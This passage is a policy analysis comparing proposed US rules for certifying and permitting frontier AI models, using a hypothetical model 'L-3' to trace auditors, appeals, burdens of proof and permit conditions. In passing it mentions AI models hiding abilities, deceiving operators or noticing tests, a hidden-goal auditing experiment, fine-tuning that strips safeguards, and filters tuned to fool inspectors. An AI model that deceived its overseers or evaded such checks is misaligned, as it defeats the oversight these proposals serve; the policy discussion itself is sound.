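A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed the evaluation. Larkspur would have run it and submitted the findings, and the office could have asked for more material. Officials would have used standard scoring guides to decide whether L-3 had sufficient safeguards, so a model with dangerous knowledge could have passed if its safeguards worked. The office could not have required tests for any other risk, such as deception or loss of human control.

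Comparing people with and without the model is the right basic idea, since some dangerous information is already available in libraries. But the bill didn't specify which people to compare. Suppose 10,000 beginners try to make a weapon, and L-3 raises each one's chance of success from 0.01 to 0.02 percent. The expected number of successes rises from one to two. If 20 experts also try, and L-3 raises each one's chance from 30 to 40 percent, their expected number of successes rises from six to eight. L-3 therefore adds more expected successes among the experts than among the beginners, even though it doubles the beginners' chances and raises the experts' by only a third.

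The baseline excluded help from every covered frontier model, but not from models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Larkspur therefore could not have argued that L-3 was harmless because a rival's covered model already gave the same help. But as the smaller models improved, an updated baseline would rise, and L-3 could become more dangerous without adding more risk in the bill's sense.

The method of testing can determine whether an official finds that AI adds a large risk or none, as two trials from 2025 show. Anthropic asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. That summer Active Site, a research group, had 153 beginners attempt tasks in a laboratory that resembled steps in making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks,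 compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance.

The laboratory trial was also too small to rule out a serious effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, n is about 432, so the trial would need 864 people, more than five times as many as took part. Few applicants could arrange that for every release, and officials will usually have to rely on cheaper tests that only suggest what people would achieve.

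Limiting the bill to five threats made it easier to apply, but left out the misconduct that is hardest to measure when models can detect that they are being tested. In its review of OpenAI's 2026 framework, the Institute for Security and Technology says that even the chemical, biological and cyber fields lack agreed evaluation methods.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, by contrast, a developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. Suppose L-3 would bring benefits worth $50 billion but had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so L-3 would pass, even if all of that damage came on top of the baseline. Larkspur could estimate the benefits from its sales, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability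 of catastrophe. An applicant could therefore pass by choosing a low figure.

### Certification by the developer or the user

The cheapest option is for a company to certify itself, and American law often accepts a company's own statement. Carmakers, for example, certify that their cars meet federal safety standards. However, *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites a definition of certification that requires an independent body.

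U.S. Senator John Thune's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312) would have used a similar system for some AI. As introduced, it covered AI used for significant decisions in critical infrastructure, criminal justice and the collection of biometric data without consent, and did not target frontier models specifically. The organization that deployed such a system would have certified to the Commerce Department that the system met federal testing standards. If an electricity company used L-3 to run part of the grid, the company would have signed the certification, and Larkspur would have had to give the company information. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

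The signer would have paid for the tests and been responsible for the result. It could not certify a system if it would have known, with reasonable care, that the statement was materially false. When it found a problem, it had to notify the department, fix the problem and report within ten days. The maximum fine was $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater, and the department could ban an intentional violator from deploying such systems.

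Self-certification works fairly well for cars because the standards are objective and the government can buy a car and crash it. Officials could buy access to L-3 as ordinary customers and repeat some of Larkspur's tests. They couldn't do this for an unreleased model, and they have few objective standards to test against. If developers were certifying their own products without properly checking them, every certificate would show a pass and outsiders would discover all the serious faults.

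### Private auditors

The FRONTIER Act would have developers hire outside reviewers, at two levels of scrutiny. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework, which would have to meet minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would set for all frameworks.

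Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the precautions were adequate, including for models used only inside the company, and report at least every six months. Its report would go to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't have a damaging passage removed first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether those fixes were enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

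This arrangement certifies a company's precautions more than a particular product. Larkspur could release L-4 between two reports without waiting for an auditor. But a verifier who learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds would have to report this within a week.

OpenAI, too, proposes yearly audits, along with separate technical assessments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, would certify the organizations that carry out these assessments. CAISI would also write the methods and could give grants to new assessors.

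In both plans the developer pays the auditor. The House bill bars financial interests between the two companies and payments that depend on the audit's outcome, but an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to report favorably. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes sending the fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotating the examiners and limiting how much of an auditor's revenue could come from one developer. The limit would be hard to set. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and an auditor that served all five equally and had no other work would get 20 percent of its revenue from each.

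The plans differ most on liability. Under the House bill, people could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed only if the verifier's deliberate misconduct led to death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The bill probably limits liability because no small firm could pay for a disaster costing billions. ARI accepts some protection while the government examines the same developers, but thinks immunity for careless verifiers would be disastrous once officials depended on them. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harm, but doesn't say who should be responsible for an auditor's mistake.

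ARI is right on this point. A verifier could lose its license under the House bill, but one about to lose its largest client may fear that loss more. Capped liability with compulsory insurance would be a reasonable compromise, because an insurer would have its own reasons to check the verifier's work.

The Institute for Security and Technology also points out that hardly any qualified auditors exist. Ziosi and her coauthors conclude that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. The shortage makes independence harder. Since working on that report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports. None of these moves is improper, but the same few people are likely to write the rules, do the audits and work for the companies.

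Rubber-stamping would be a concern if developers dropped auditors who criticized them, or if government testers kept finding faults that auditors had missed. A high pass rate alone would be weaker evidence, since careful developers should pass. ARI would have two examiners assess the same things, with a review if their findings differed markedly. The House bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on the verifiers' independence.

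### How European certifiers are paid and punished

The European Union already has a large system of this kind for products such as medical devices. In a *conformity assessment*, the manufacturer gathers evidence that its product meets the legal requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. For riskier devices it must also hire a *notified body*, usually a private company that a national authority has judged competent. The manufacturer can't legally sell these devices without the notified body's certificate.

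The AI Act extends this method to high-risk uses. Most developers of software that ranks job applicants or marks exams would assess their own products, while some biometric systems and AI in medical devices need assessment by a notified body. General-purpose models such as L-3 don't go through conformity assessment.

The manufacturer pays the notified body and remains responsible for the product. Notified bodies must normally carry liability insurance and can lose their official status. The best-known failure involved breast implants made by the French company PIP. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, but PIP filled many implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections it knew were coming. French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. In 2021 a Paris appeal court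 found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The EU has since required unannounced inspections of device makers. AI auditors would need a similar power, just as chip inspectors would.

### An industry body under government supervision

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modeled his plan for AI on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, which works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Claims Journal (2026) reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. The Trump administration was considering a similar body that would report to the SEC, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026).

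Under Google's version, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the fullest account of how such a body could work. All frontier developers would have to obey it. Its staff would examine their training, testing and monitoring, and models would have to pass safety tests even for internal use. The body could also license the safety officers who sign each developer's evaluations, and an officer who signed a false evaluation could lose the right to practice.

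Hassabis wants developers to pay for experts and computing. Thomas prefers to charge computing providers, who would pass the charge on to all their customers, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. That safeguard would be weaker against Google, which both sells computing and builds frontier models.

Developers would presumably remain liable for the harm their models cause. Courts have generally protected FINRA from damages claims over its regulatory decisions, and an AI body would probably get the same protection. Its supervisor could still punish it for failing to enforce the rules.

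Thomas tries to prevent capture mainly through the board. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. But a new independent governor would need the votes of a majority of each group, so the companies could reject every candidate known for being strict. Thomas also expects rivals to want one another investigated. That holds for rules that burden one company more than the rest, but all the members would benefit from a test that every model passes.

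The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites an earlier argument in the same publication that bodies like FINRA are opaque and unaccountable, but says one may suit AI. Publishing the test standards and the reasons for each decision would help outsiders judge whether such a body is fair. It would be a warning sign if the standards always matched what the largest members already did, or if only small members ever failed.

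### Government testers

S. 2938, the September 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would assign testing to the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and has staff who can handle classified tests. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a program of classified evaluations, blind tests and attacks at least as strong as those that real users attempt. The testers would also look for scheming by a model, such as deceiving operators or hiding abilities, which S. 5616 left out.

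Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in the department's testing before deployment, and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The fine for refusing would be at least $1 million a day. But developers appear to need only to take part, not to pass, before they deploy a model. If so, the department would be testing models more than certifying them, and L-3 could go on sale even if it did badly.

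Taxpayers would presumably pay for government testing, and the cost is a serious problem. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. S. 5616 authorized $50 million for its office, which would cover 50 such engineers and leave nothing for computers. Thomas doubts that Congress would pay civil servants that much, which is one reason he prefers an industry body. The Institute for Security and Technology argues, however, that with so few developers, government testing could be quicker to set up than a private market and easier to keep independent. ARI would also start with government examiners, and would keep them permanently, even after private verifiers arrived.

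The developer would remain liable for harm, but victims could seldom sue the testers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people could not sue the government for negligently certifying an airliner.

Government testers can be captured too. CAISI tests models under agreements with the developers, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's evaluations, however rigorous, are not independent of the industry. A president could also pressure testers to pass a friendly company. Signs of capture or political pressure would include test methods written largely by developers, officials leaving to join companies they had just tested, and different results for similar models without a published explanation.

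Officials could check any certifier by giving it a model with a hidden fault. Anthropic tried this in 2025 by training a model to pursue a secret goal and asking four teams to find that goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A certifier with only a customer's access could therefore approve a dangerous model even if it were honest and well paid.

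## Deciding an application: time limits, refusals and appeals

A certifier can report that L-3 is dangerous, but an official or a judge still has to stop the release. Larkspur needs to know how long that person may take to decide, and whether it can release L-3 if no decision comes in that time.

S. 5616, the 2024 U.S. Senate bill that would have compared a model's risk with a baseline, set time limits for most of the process. Its sponsors wanted reviews before deployment "similar to CFIUS", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office. CFIUS is the committee that checks foreign investments in American companies for threats to national security.

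### L-3's path through S. 5616

Suppose the bill had become law and Larkspur wants to launch L-3 on March 1. It runs the government's evaluation and sends the findings, with a written notice, to the new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office accepts the notice on December 1. If the under secretary who runs the office opposes the release and Larkspur uses every remedy in turn, the latest dates are these:

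| Step | Time allowed | Latest date | Days since acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office accepts the notice | No limit | December 1 | 0 |
| The office completes its review | 90 days | March 1 | 90 |
| The office tells Larkspur the result | 5 days | March 6 | 95 |
| The office completes a second review at Larkspur's request | 90 days | June 4 | 185 |
| The office tells Larkspur the result | 5 days | June 9 | 190 |
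| The Secretary of Commerce decides Larkspur's appeal | 90 days | September 7 | 280 |

The total of 280 days assumes that Larkspur responds to each refusal the same day. If its engineers spent two months strengthening L-3's filters before the second review, the last decision would come in early November, almost a year after the notice.

Larkspur could save time by skipping the second review, because the bill lets a developer appeal to the Secretary as soon as the office prohibits its model. The Secretary's decision would then come by June 4, after 185 days. A direct appeal makes more sense for a developer that thinks the office misread the evidence, and a second review makes more sense for one that has changed its model or has new evidence. The bill does not limit how many reviews a developer may request.

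The first deadline is 90 days from the day the office *accepts* the notice, but the bill neither defines acceptance nor limits how long it may take. An overworked office could delay the start by weeks by repeatedly asking for missing details. CFIUS's review period also starts on acceptance, and companies sometimes withdraw a notice and refile it to give the committee more time. For a second review, the bill prevents a delayed start by counting from the day the office receives the request.

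If the under secretary prohibits L-3, the office must explain why, and may add technical advice. This is useful to Larkspur, which could otherwise spend months fixing the wrong fault. The appeal is less useful, because it goes to the under secretary's boss. A company that believed the White House wanted to punish it would gain little by appealing from one presidential appointee to another. The bill doesn't mention appeals to a court, though Larkspur could presumably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal judges overturn arbitrary agency decisions.

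### Whether Larkspur has to wait

Section 8(d) of the bill requires a developer to evaluate a model, notify the under secretary and submit its findings before deployment. The section doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply. Another section makes it illegal to deploy a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but nobody has prohibited L-3 when Larkspur sends its notice. Read literally, the bill would let Larkspur send the notice and launch L-3 on the same day.

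If the under secretary prohibited L-3 in March, Larkspur would have to withdraw it. Anyone who knowingly deployed it after that could go to prison for up to ten years, and Larkspur could face fines of up to $1 million a day. These penalties would probably work if L-3 ran only on Larkspur's machines, but if Larkspur had published the weights in December, people would have had three months to copy them.

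The sponsors can hardly have intended this, since they called the process a pre-deployment review. The likely remedy is in section 8(e), which allows the Secretary to set timelines for the developer's duties. The Secretary could require notice at least 95 days before a launch, and Larkspur would then have to wait. But section 8(e) doesn't require the Secretary to set any timelines. Congress could have closed the gap by forbidding deployment until the office had cleared the model or the office's time to review it had run out.

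Even with such a rule, Larkspur would not need approval under S. 5616, which is a notice-and-block regime. The office may review a model but does not have to, and if it did nothing, Larkspur could launch when the notice period ended.

The under secretary can prohibit a model only by telling the developer within five days of completing the review, so a prohibition would be invalid if the office completed its review on March 1 and told Larkspur on March 10. The bill doesn't say what happens if the review takes more than 90 days. The Supreme Court ruled in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) that an agency doesn't automatically lose its power to act by missing a statutory deadline. The office might therefore be able to prohibit L-3 on day 120, after Larkspur had started selling it. A better bill would say whether the power to prohibit ends with the review period.

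### Scores and judges in the 2024 model act

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act, by contrast, would require Larkspur to get a permit before deploying L-3, so L-3 would stay off the market if officials did nothing.

The agency would score each application against its criteria, and judges chosen at random would take part in the decision. A rejected developer could appeal within the system, and the drafters expected some developers to go on to court.

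Scoring helps an applicant see where its plan fell short, but adding up the scores can hide a serious fault. Suppose L-3 gets 95 out of 100 for security against theft and 20 for its safeguards against biological weapons. Its average of 57.5 would be enough to pass if the pass mark were 50. A minimum score for each serious danger would prevent this. One reviewer, generally sympathetic to the act, thought that developers could game any purely technical set of rules, so officials would need discretion. The reviewer accepted that officials could also use that discretion to favor particular companies.

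Assigning judges at random stops companies from seeking out a lenient judge and politicians from choosing a hostile one. The same reviewer worried that random assignment would also make the result depend partly on luck, which would be bad for both business and safety. Another reader wanted experts to decide the technical questions and judges to step in only to make sure the process was fair. This division seems better, because most disputes would be about matters such as whether a filter can be broken, which few judges know much about.

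The reviewer's more fundamental objection was that repeated appeals protect against wrongly refusing a permit, when the reviewer was more afraid of letting a dangerous model through. Criminal courts allow a convicted person repeated appeals because they most want to avoid punishing the innocent.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each decision-maker has a chance e of getting a case wrong, whether the model is safe or dangerous, and that only developers can ask for another decision. If a developer keeps asking until it wins or has had k decisions, then

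chance that a safe model stays blocked = eᵏ

chance that a dangerous model gets through = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If each decision independently has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a single decision has a 10 percent chance of blocking a safe model and the same chance of letting a dangerous one through. Allowing one appeal lowers the chance that a safe model stays blocked to 1 percent, but raises the chance that a dangerous one gets through to 19 percent. With three decisions, as in S. 5616, those chances are 0.1 percent and 27 percent.

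Real decisions are not independent in this way, because an official hearing an appeal can read the first official's reasons, and a developer may have made its model safer in the meantime. But the direction of the effect is clear in any system where only the applicant can appeal. An agency could offset it by reviewing a random sample of approvals a second time, or by letting other government departments challenge approvals.

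### Rules that are easier to tighten than to relax

One reader of the model act objected that the agency would need formal findings to relax its rules but not to tighten them. The reader was also startled by how little notice the agency would have to give of new rules, and counted at least 50 measures in the act without precedent in federal legislation. The reader argued that trying so many at once would create too many points of failure, and that nobody could tell afterward which measures had been good ideas.

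Defenders of the act argued that the agency needs broad discretion to put up temporary barriers quickly. A new training method can change what models can do within months, and writing an ordinary federal rule often takes more than a year. They also argued that if a disaster suddenly made Congress willing to act, it would help to have a complete bill ready, even one that had no chance in 2024. The Center for AI Policy invited congressional offices to use part or all of the text and offered to adapt it for them, which somewhat weakens the complaint that the group was trying to do everything at once.

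The first argument supports fast action better than it supports permanent restrictions. A rule tightened in a hurry could expire after a year unless the agency made the findings it had skipped. The agency could then respond to an emergency, and its mistakes would lapse without anyone having to prove they were mistakes.

### Access without a veto: the AI Safety Board bill

None of the 2026 proposals in this comparison had become law by December. The Senate Democrats' AI Safety Board bill would require developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. To launch L-3 on March 1, Larkspur would have to provide access by January 15. Senators Mark Warner and Brian Schatz tried to pass the bill, but opponents blocked it in September. In October, Schatz was still arguing that Congress needed rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight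 As Tech Goes Rogue*).

Access lets testers look for problems, but it doesn't by itself let them stop a release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that a Warner bill from July, S. 5061, would require providers to turn over a model's weights and the software needed to run it. But providers could release the model before the National Security Agency had finished its tests. If the agency found a serious fault in L-3 on February 27, it would have to persuade Larkspur to wait or find another law that let the government intervene.

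### The Senate negotiators' draft

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, spent September negotiating a stronger bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Companies would have a *duty of care* to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

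That last power could matter more than the right to sue. With thin evidence, Larkspur could lose if it had to prove that its precautions were reasonable, but win if the government had to prove them unreasonable.

The Senate AI safety bill progressed more slowly than supporters had hoped. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had published no text and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Before the August recess, Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety.

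In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, ARI (2026) and other organizations called for a bigger government role, asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The last request conflicts with the draft, which would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own six principles on October 7 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). She had earlier said that meaningful legislation would have the most powerful models tested at the national laboratories.

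### Anthropic's draft

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). California's AI law defines catastrophic risk using similar figures, but it uses that definition mainly to decide what developers must disclose.

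Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., for an order to suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). According to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026), the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

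Hashim argues that the draft might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. He cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objected that the judge would not have to consider the harm from *failing* to block a model. The draft would also bar state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

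Anthropic called the draft's policies "sensible" and said they matched its published framework. The company also had reason to want a judge involved, because export controls had cut off access to two of its models for more than two weeks in June. Hashim reads the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from a capricious government. A judge with a lifetime appointment is a better safeguard against such a government than an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

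The narrow grounds for blocking a model are harder to defend. In June, Amodei's test was whether a model met "high standards of safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A model can fall well short of a high standard without threatening an imminent disaster. Suppose testers find that L-3 can help a beginner with most of the steps in making a pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone planning an attack. Under S. 5616, the office could prohibit L-3 because its safeguards were insufficient. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, and it could well fail.

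The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but the department could act first. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a provisional order that would expire after 45 days, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue on a preliminary determination. A final order would need a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, unless the danger was too urgent. An automatic expiry date is a sensible compromise between Anthropic's worry about abuse and its critics' worry about delay, particularly if a judge had to approve any renewal.

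By October 20 Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would revise its wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The company suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published another House proposal, an outline of bipartisan AI safety legislation (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by January will lapse.

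### Who has to prove what

The proposals differ most clearly on four points:

| Proposal | Who must prove its case | If officials do nothing | Who hears a challenge | Mistake the drafters guard against most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | The developer supplies evidence, but the office must find the safeguards insufficient | Release is legal, perhaps after a waiting period | The Secretary of Commerce | Blocking a safe model, given two further decisions after a refusal |
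| 2024 model act | The developer | Release is illegal | An appeal within the system, then the courts | Releasing a dangerous model, though the appeals work against this |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Not settled; developers might have to show reasonable steps | Release appears to be legal | A federal court | Not settled |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department | Release is legal | A federal judge makes the first decision | Blocking a safe model |

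The access duty in the AI Safety Board bill doesn't settle any of these points by itself.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with tests that models may recognize or that have too few participants. If experts split evenly over L-3's safeguards, L-3 would be illegal under the model act because Larkspur hadn't shown that it was safe, but could be sold under Anthropic's draft because the department hadn't shown that it was dangerous.

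How sure officials should be before they block a model depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, H the damage if officials release a dangerous model, and D the cost of blocking a safe one. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p × H > (1 − p) × D, or p > D / (D + H)

If blocking L-3 wrongly would cost $1 billion and releasing it wrongly would cost $100 billion, officials should block it whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1 percent. If releasing it wrongly would cost only $2 billion, they should block it only when the chance exceeds about 33 percent. Requiring proof that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous makes sense only if the two mistakes cost about the same.

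This is an argument for putting the burden of proof on developers when the possible harm is extreme, and on the government otherwise. It doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can measure p or H reliably, and an official who wanted to hurt a company could always imagine a large enough H. The loss from a wrongful block also includes the useful work customers would have done with the model. A law could limit abuse by requiring officials to publish their estimates and letting a judge check whether those estimates were reasonable.

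### When models arrive faster than decisions

A 90-day review sounds short, but developers release models much faster than companies release aircraft or drugs. Suppose that a developer releases four models in seven weeks, as one leading company did in the autumn of 2026. If it keeps up that pace and each review takes the full 90 days, the average number of its models under review at once is

4 / 49 × 90 ≈ 7.3

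The office would be reviewing about seven models from a single company at once. If a dispute over one model ran the full 280 days, the company would have about 23 more ready for release by the end.

If five developers worked at that pace, the office would receive 149 applications a year and have about 37 reviews under way at any time. S. 5616 lets the office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service pay rules. In teams of five, they could handle ten reviews at once, or about 41 a year. The office could also hire ordinary civil servants and would borrow at least one employee from each of eight other agencies, but it would probably still fall well short. The estimate of 149 applications is high in one respect, because not every developer releases models so often and many releases are small variations on earlier ones.

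Under S. 5616, officials could let the other 108 models go without a review, but the model act would make those models wait for one. After one year the backlog would be 108 applications. At 41 reviews a year, a developer joining the end of the line would wait more than two and a half years, and its model would be worthless by then.

A *fast track* would give minor releases a shorter review. If one release in four took 90 days and the rest took 15, the average would fall to about 34 days, and the developer would have about three models under review at once instead of seven. But every developer would describe its release as minor. Officials would have to check those descriptions, perhaps by giving a random sample of fast-track models the full review and barring developers that had misdescribed theirs from the fast track.

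Approving model families would save even more. If the four releases were different sizes of the same model, the office could test the most capable one and let one decision cover all four. With one application every seven weeks, about two would be under review at once. But the largest model in a family isn't always the most dangerous. A smaller version might have weaker filters, or its developer might have given it extra training in biology, so a family approval should cover only versions with the same safeguards and no additional specialist training.

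Hiring more staff would let the office keep up, but it would not by itself shorten a review. If testers need 90 days to examine L-3, assigning a second team to L-4 doesn't speed up the decision on L-3. To run 37 reviews at once with teams of five, the office would need about 184 specialists. At the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer, they would cost $184 million a year, or about $1.2 million per application. If developers paid this as a fee, it would add less than 1 percent to the $139 million that Larkspur might spend on computing for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Large developers could therefore afford the fee, but the government might not find 184 qualified people willing to take the jobs.

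## Conditions, model changes, inspection and withdrawal of a permit

A permit for L-3 would cover the model that officials examined, used as Larkspur described. After launch, Larkspur will add customers, retrain the model and connect it to new software. A permit law therefore needs conditions that someone can check, a rule for changes, and a way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Conditions and how to check them

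Conditions let officials approve a model they wouldn't approve for unrestricted use. According to *RTFB*, thezvi's review of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model act, the agency could require outside audits, staged break-ins, limits on computation, watermarks and liability insurance. Each deployment permit would also apply to a specific set of users.

Suppose L-3's permit has four conditions:

| Condition | What an inspector would do | What the inspector could miss |
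|---|---|---|
| Only businesses with a verified identity may use L-3 | Pick accounts at random and check the documents; try to open an account with false ones | A verified customer that resells its access |
| The weights stay on approved machines | Read the access logs, hire hackers to attempt a theft, compare hashes | An authorized employee who makes a copy |
| Larkspur watches for misuse and cuts it off | Send harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts and time the response | A filter that Larkspur has tuned to the inspector's requests |
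| Larkspur reports serious incidents within 72 hours | Compare the reports with engineers' records, and interview staff in private | An incident that nobody wrote down |

Checking the monitoring condition takes fairly little effort. If Larkspur's filters miss one harmful request in ten, an inspector who submits 29 harmful test requests has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one get through.

A condition on access works only as well as the developer can apply it. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

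Inspectors also need enough access to judge a developer's compliance and enough of a record to support their findings. The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would give a developer's yearly auditor access to records, staff and systems, but would let the developer require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it hard to defend a critical finding that the developer disputes. Licensed verifiers, who examine the largest developers, would face only narrowly tailored restrictions and would have to list any serious limits on their access.

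Incident reporting is the hardest condition to enforce, because the inspector has to detect reports that were never filed. Enforcement also depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. As signed in December 2025, before its later amendments, New York's law covered events that merely increased the risk of critical harm, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Near misses are more common than disasters, so officials can learn more from them, but a developer can also argue more easily that a near miss was not an incident.

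### When a changed model needs a new permit

Larkspur can change L-3 by altering its weights or by altering what surrounds them. Either can make the original test results wrong.

Fine-tuning alters the weights, so officials can at least detect it by comparing hashes. The amount of computation used is a poor guide to how much the fine-tuning matters. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. A company that trains L-3 to fill in tax forms could therefore damage its safeguards by accident. S. 5616, the 2024 U.S. Senate bill, defines a developer to include anyone who fine-tunes a covered model. Read literally, the bill would require the tax company to run the full government evaluation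 and notify the office before selling its version.

Giving a model new tools doesn't change its weights or the hash. If testers found that L-3 could plan a fraud but had no way to move money, that finding would no longer offer any protection once Larkspur connected it to a payment system. But a rule that covered every new feature would be absurd. Under the 2024 model act, a developer would need a new training permit to add features that the original permit didn't include. In thezvi's review, Google's Gemini interpreted this clause to mean that even a button for clearing the chat history might count as a new feature, while making the model faster would not, although the review points out that speed matters more to safety.

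Longer running time is easy to overlook because the product looks the same. Suppose testers gave L-3 an hour for each hacking exercise, and it has a 2 percent chance of breaking in during any one hour. A one-hour test will usually show nothing. If Larkspur later lets customers run L-3 for a whole day, the chance of a break-in is

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38

This assumes that each hour is an independent attempt. A model would do worse if it repeated its mistakes and better if it learned from them.

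The system prompt is the instructions a developer places before every conversation. Engineers can rewrite it in a minute, and most edits affect only tone. In May 2025, however, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization, a change that an inspection of the model's weights alone would not have detected.

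It is better to judge a change by whether it could make any of the evidence in the application untrue than by its size or type. If Larkspur showed that L-3 was safe with a one-hour limit and no access to money, changing either condition requires new evidence, but adding a button does not.

### Reapplying, or agreeing on changes in advance

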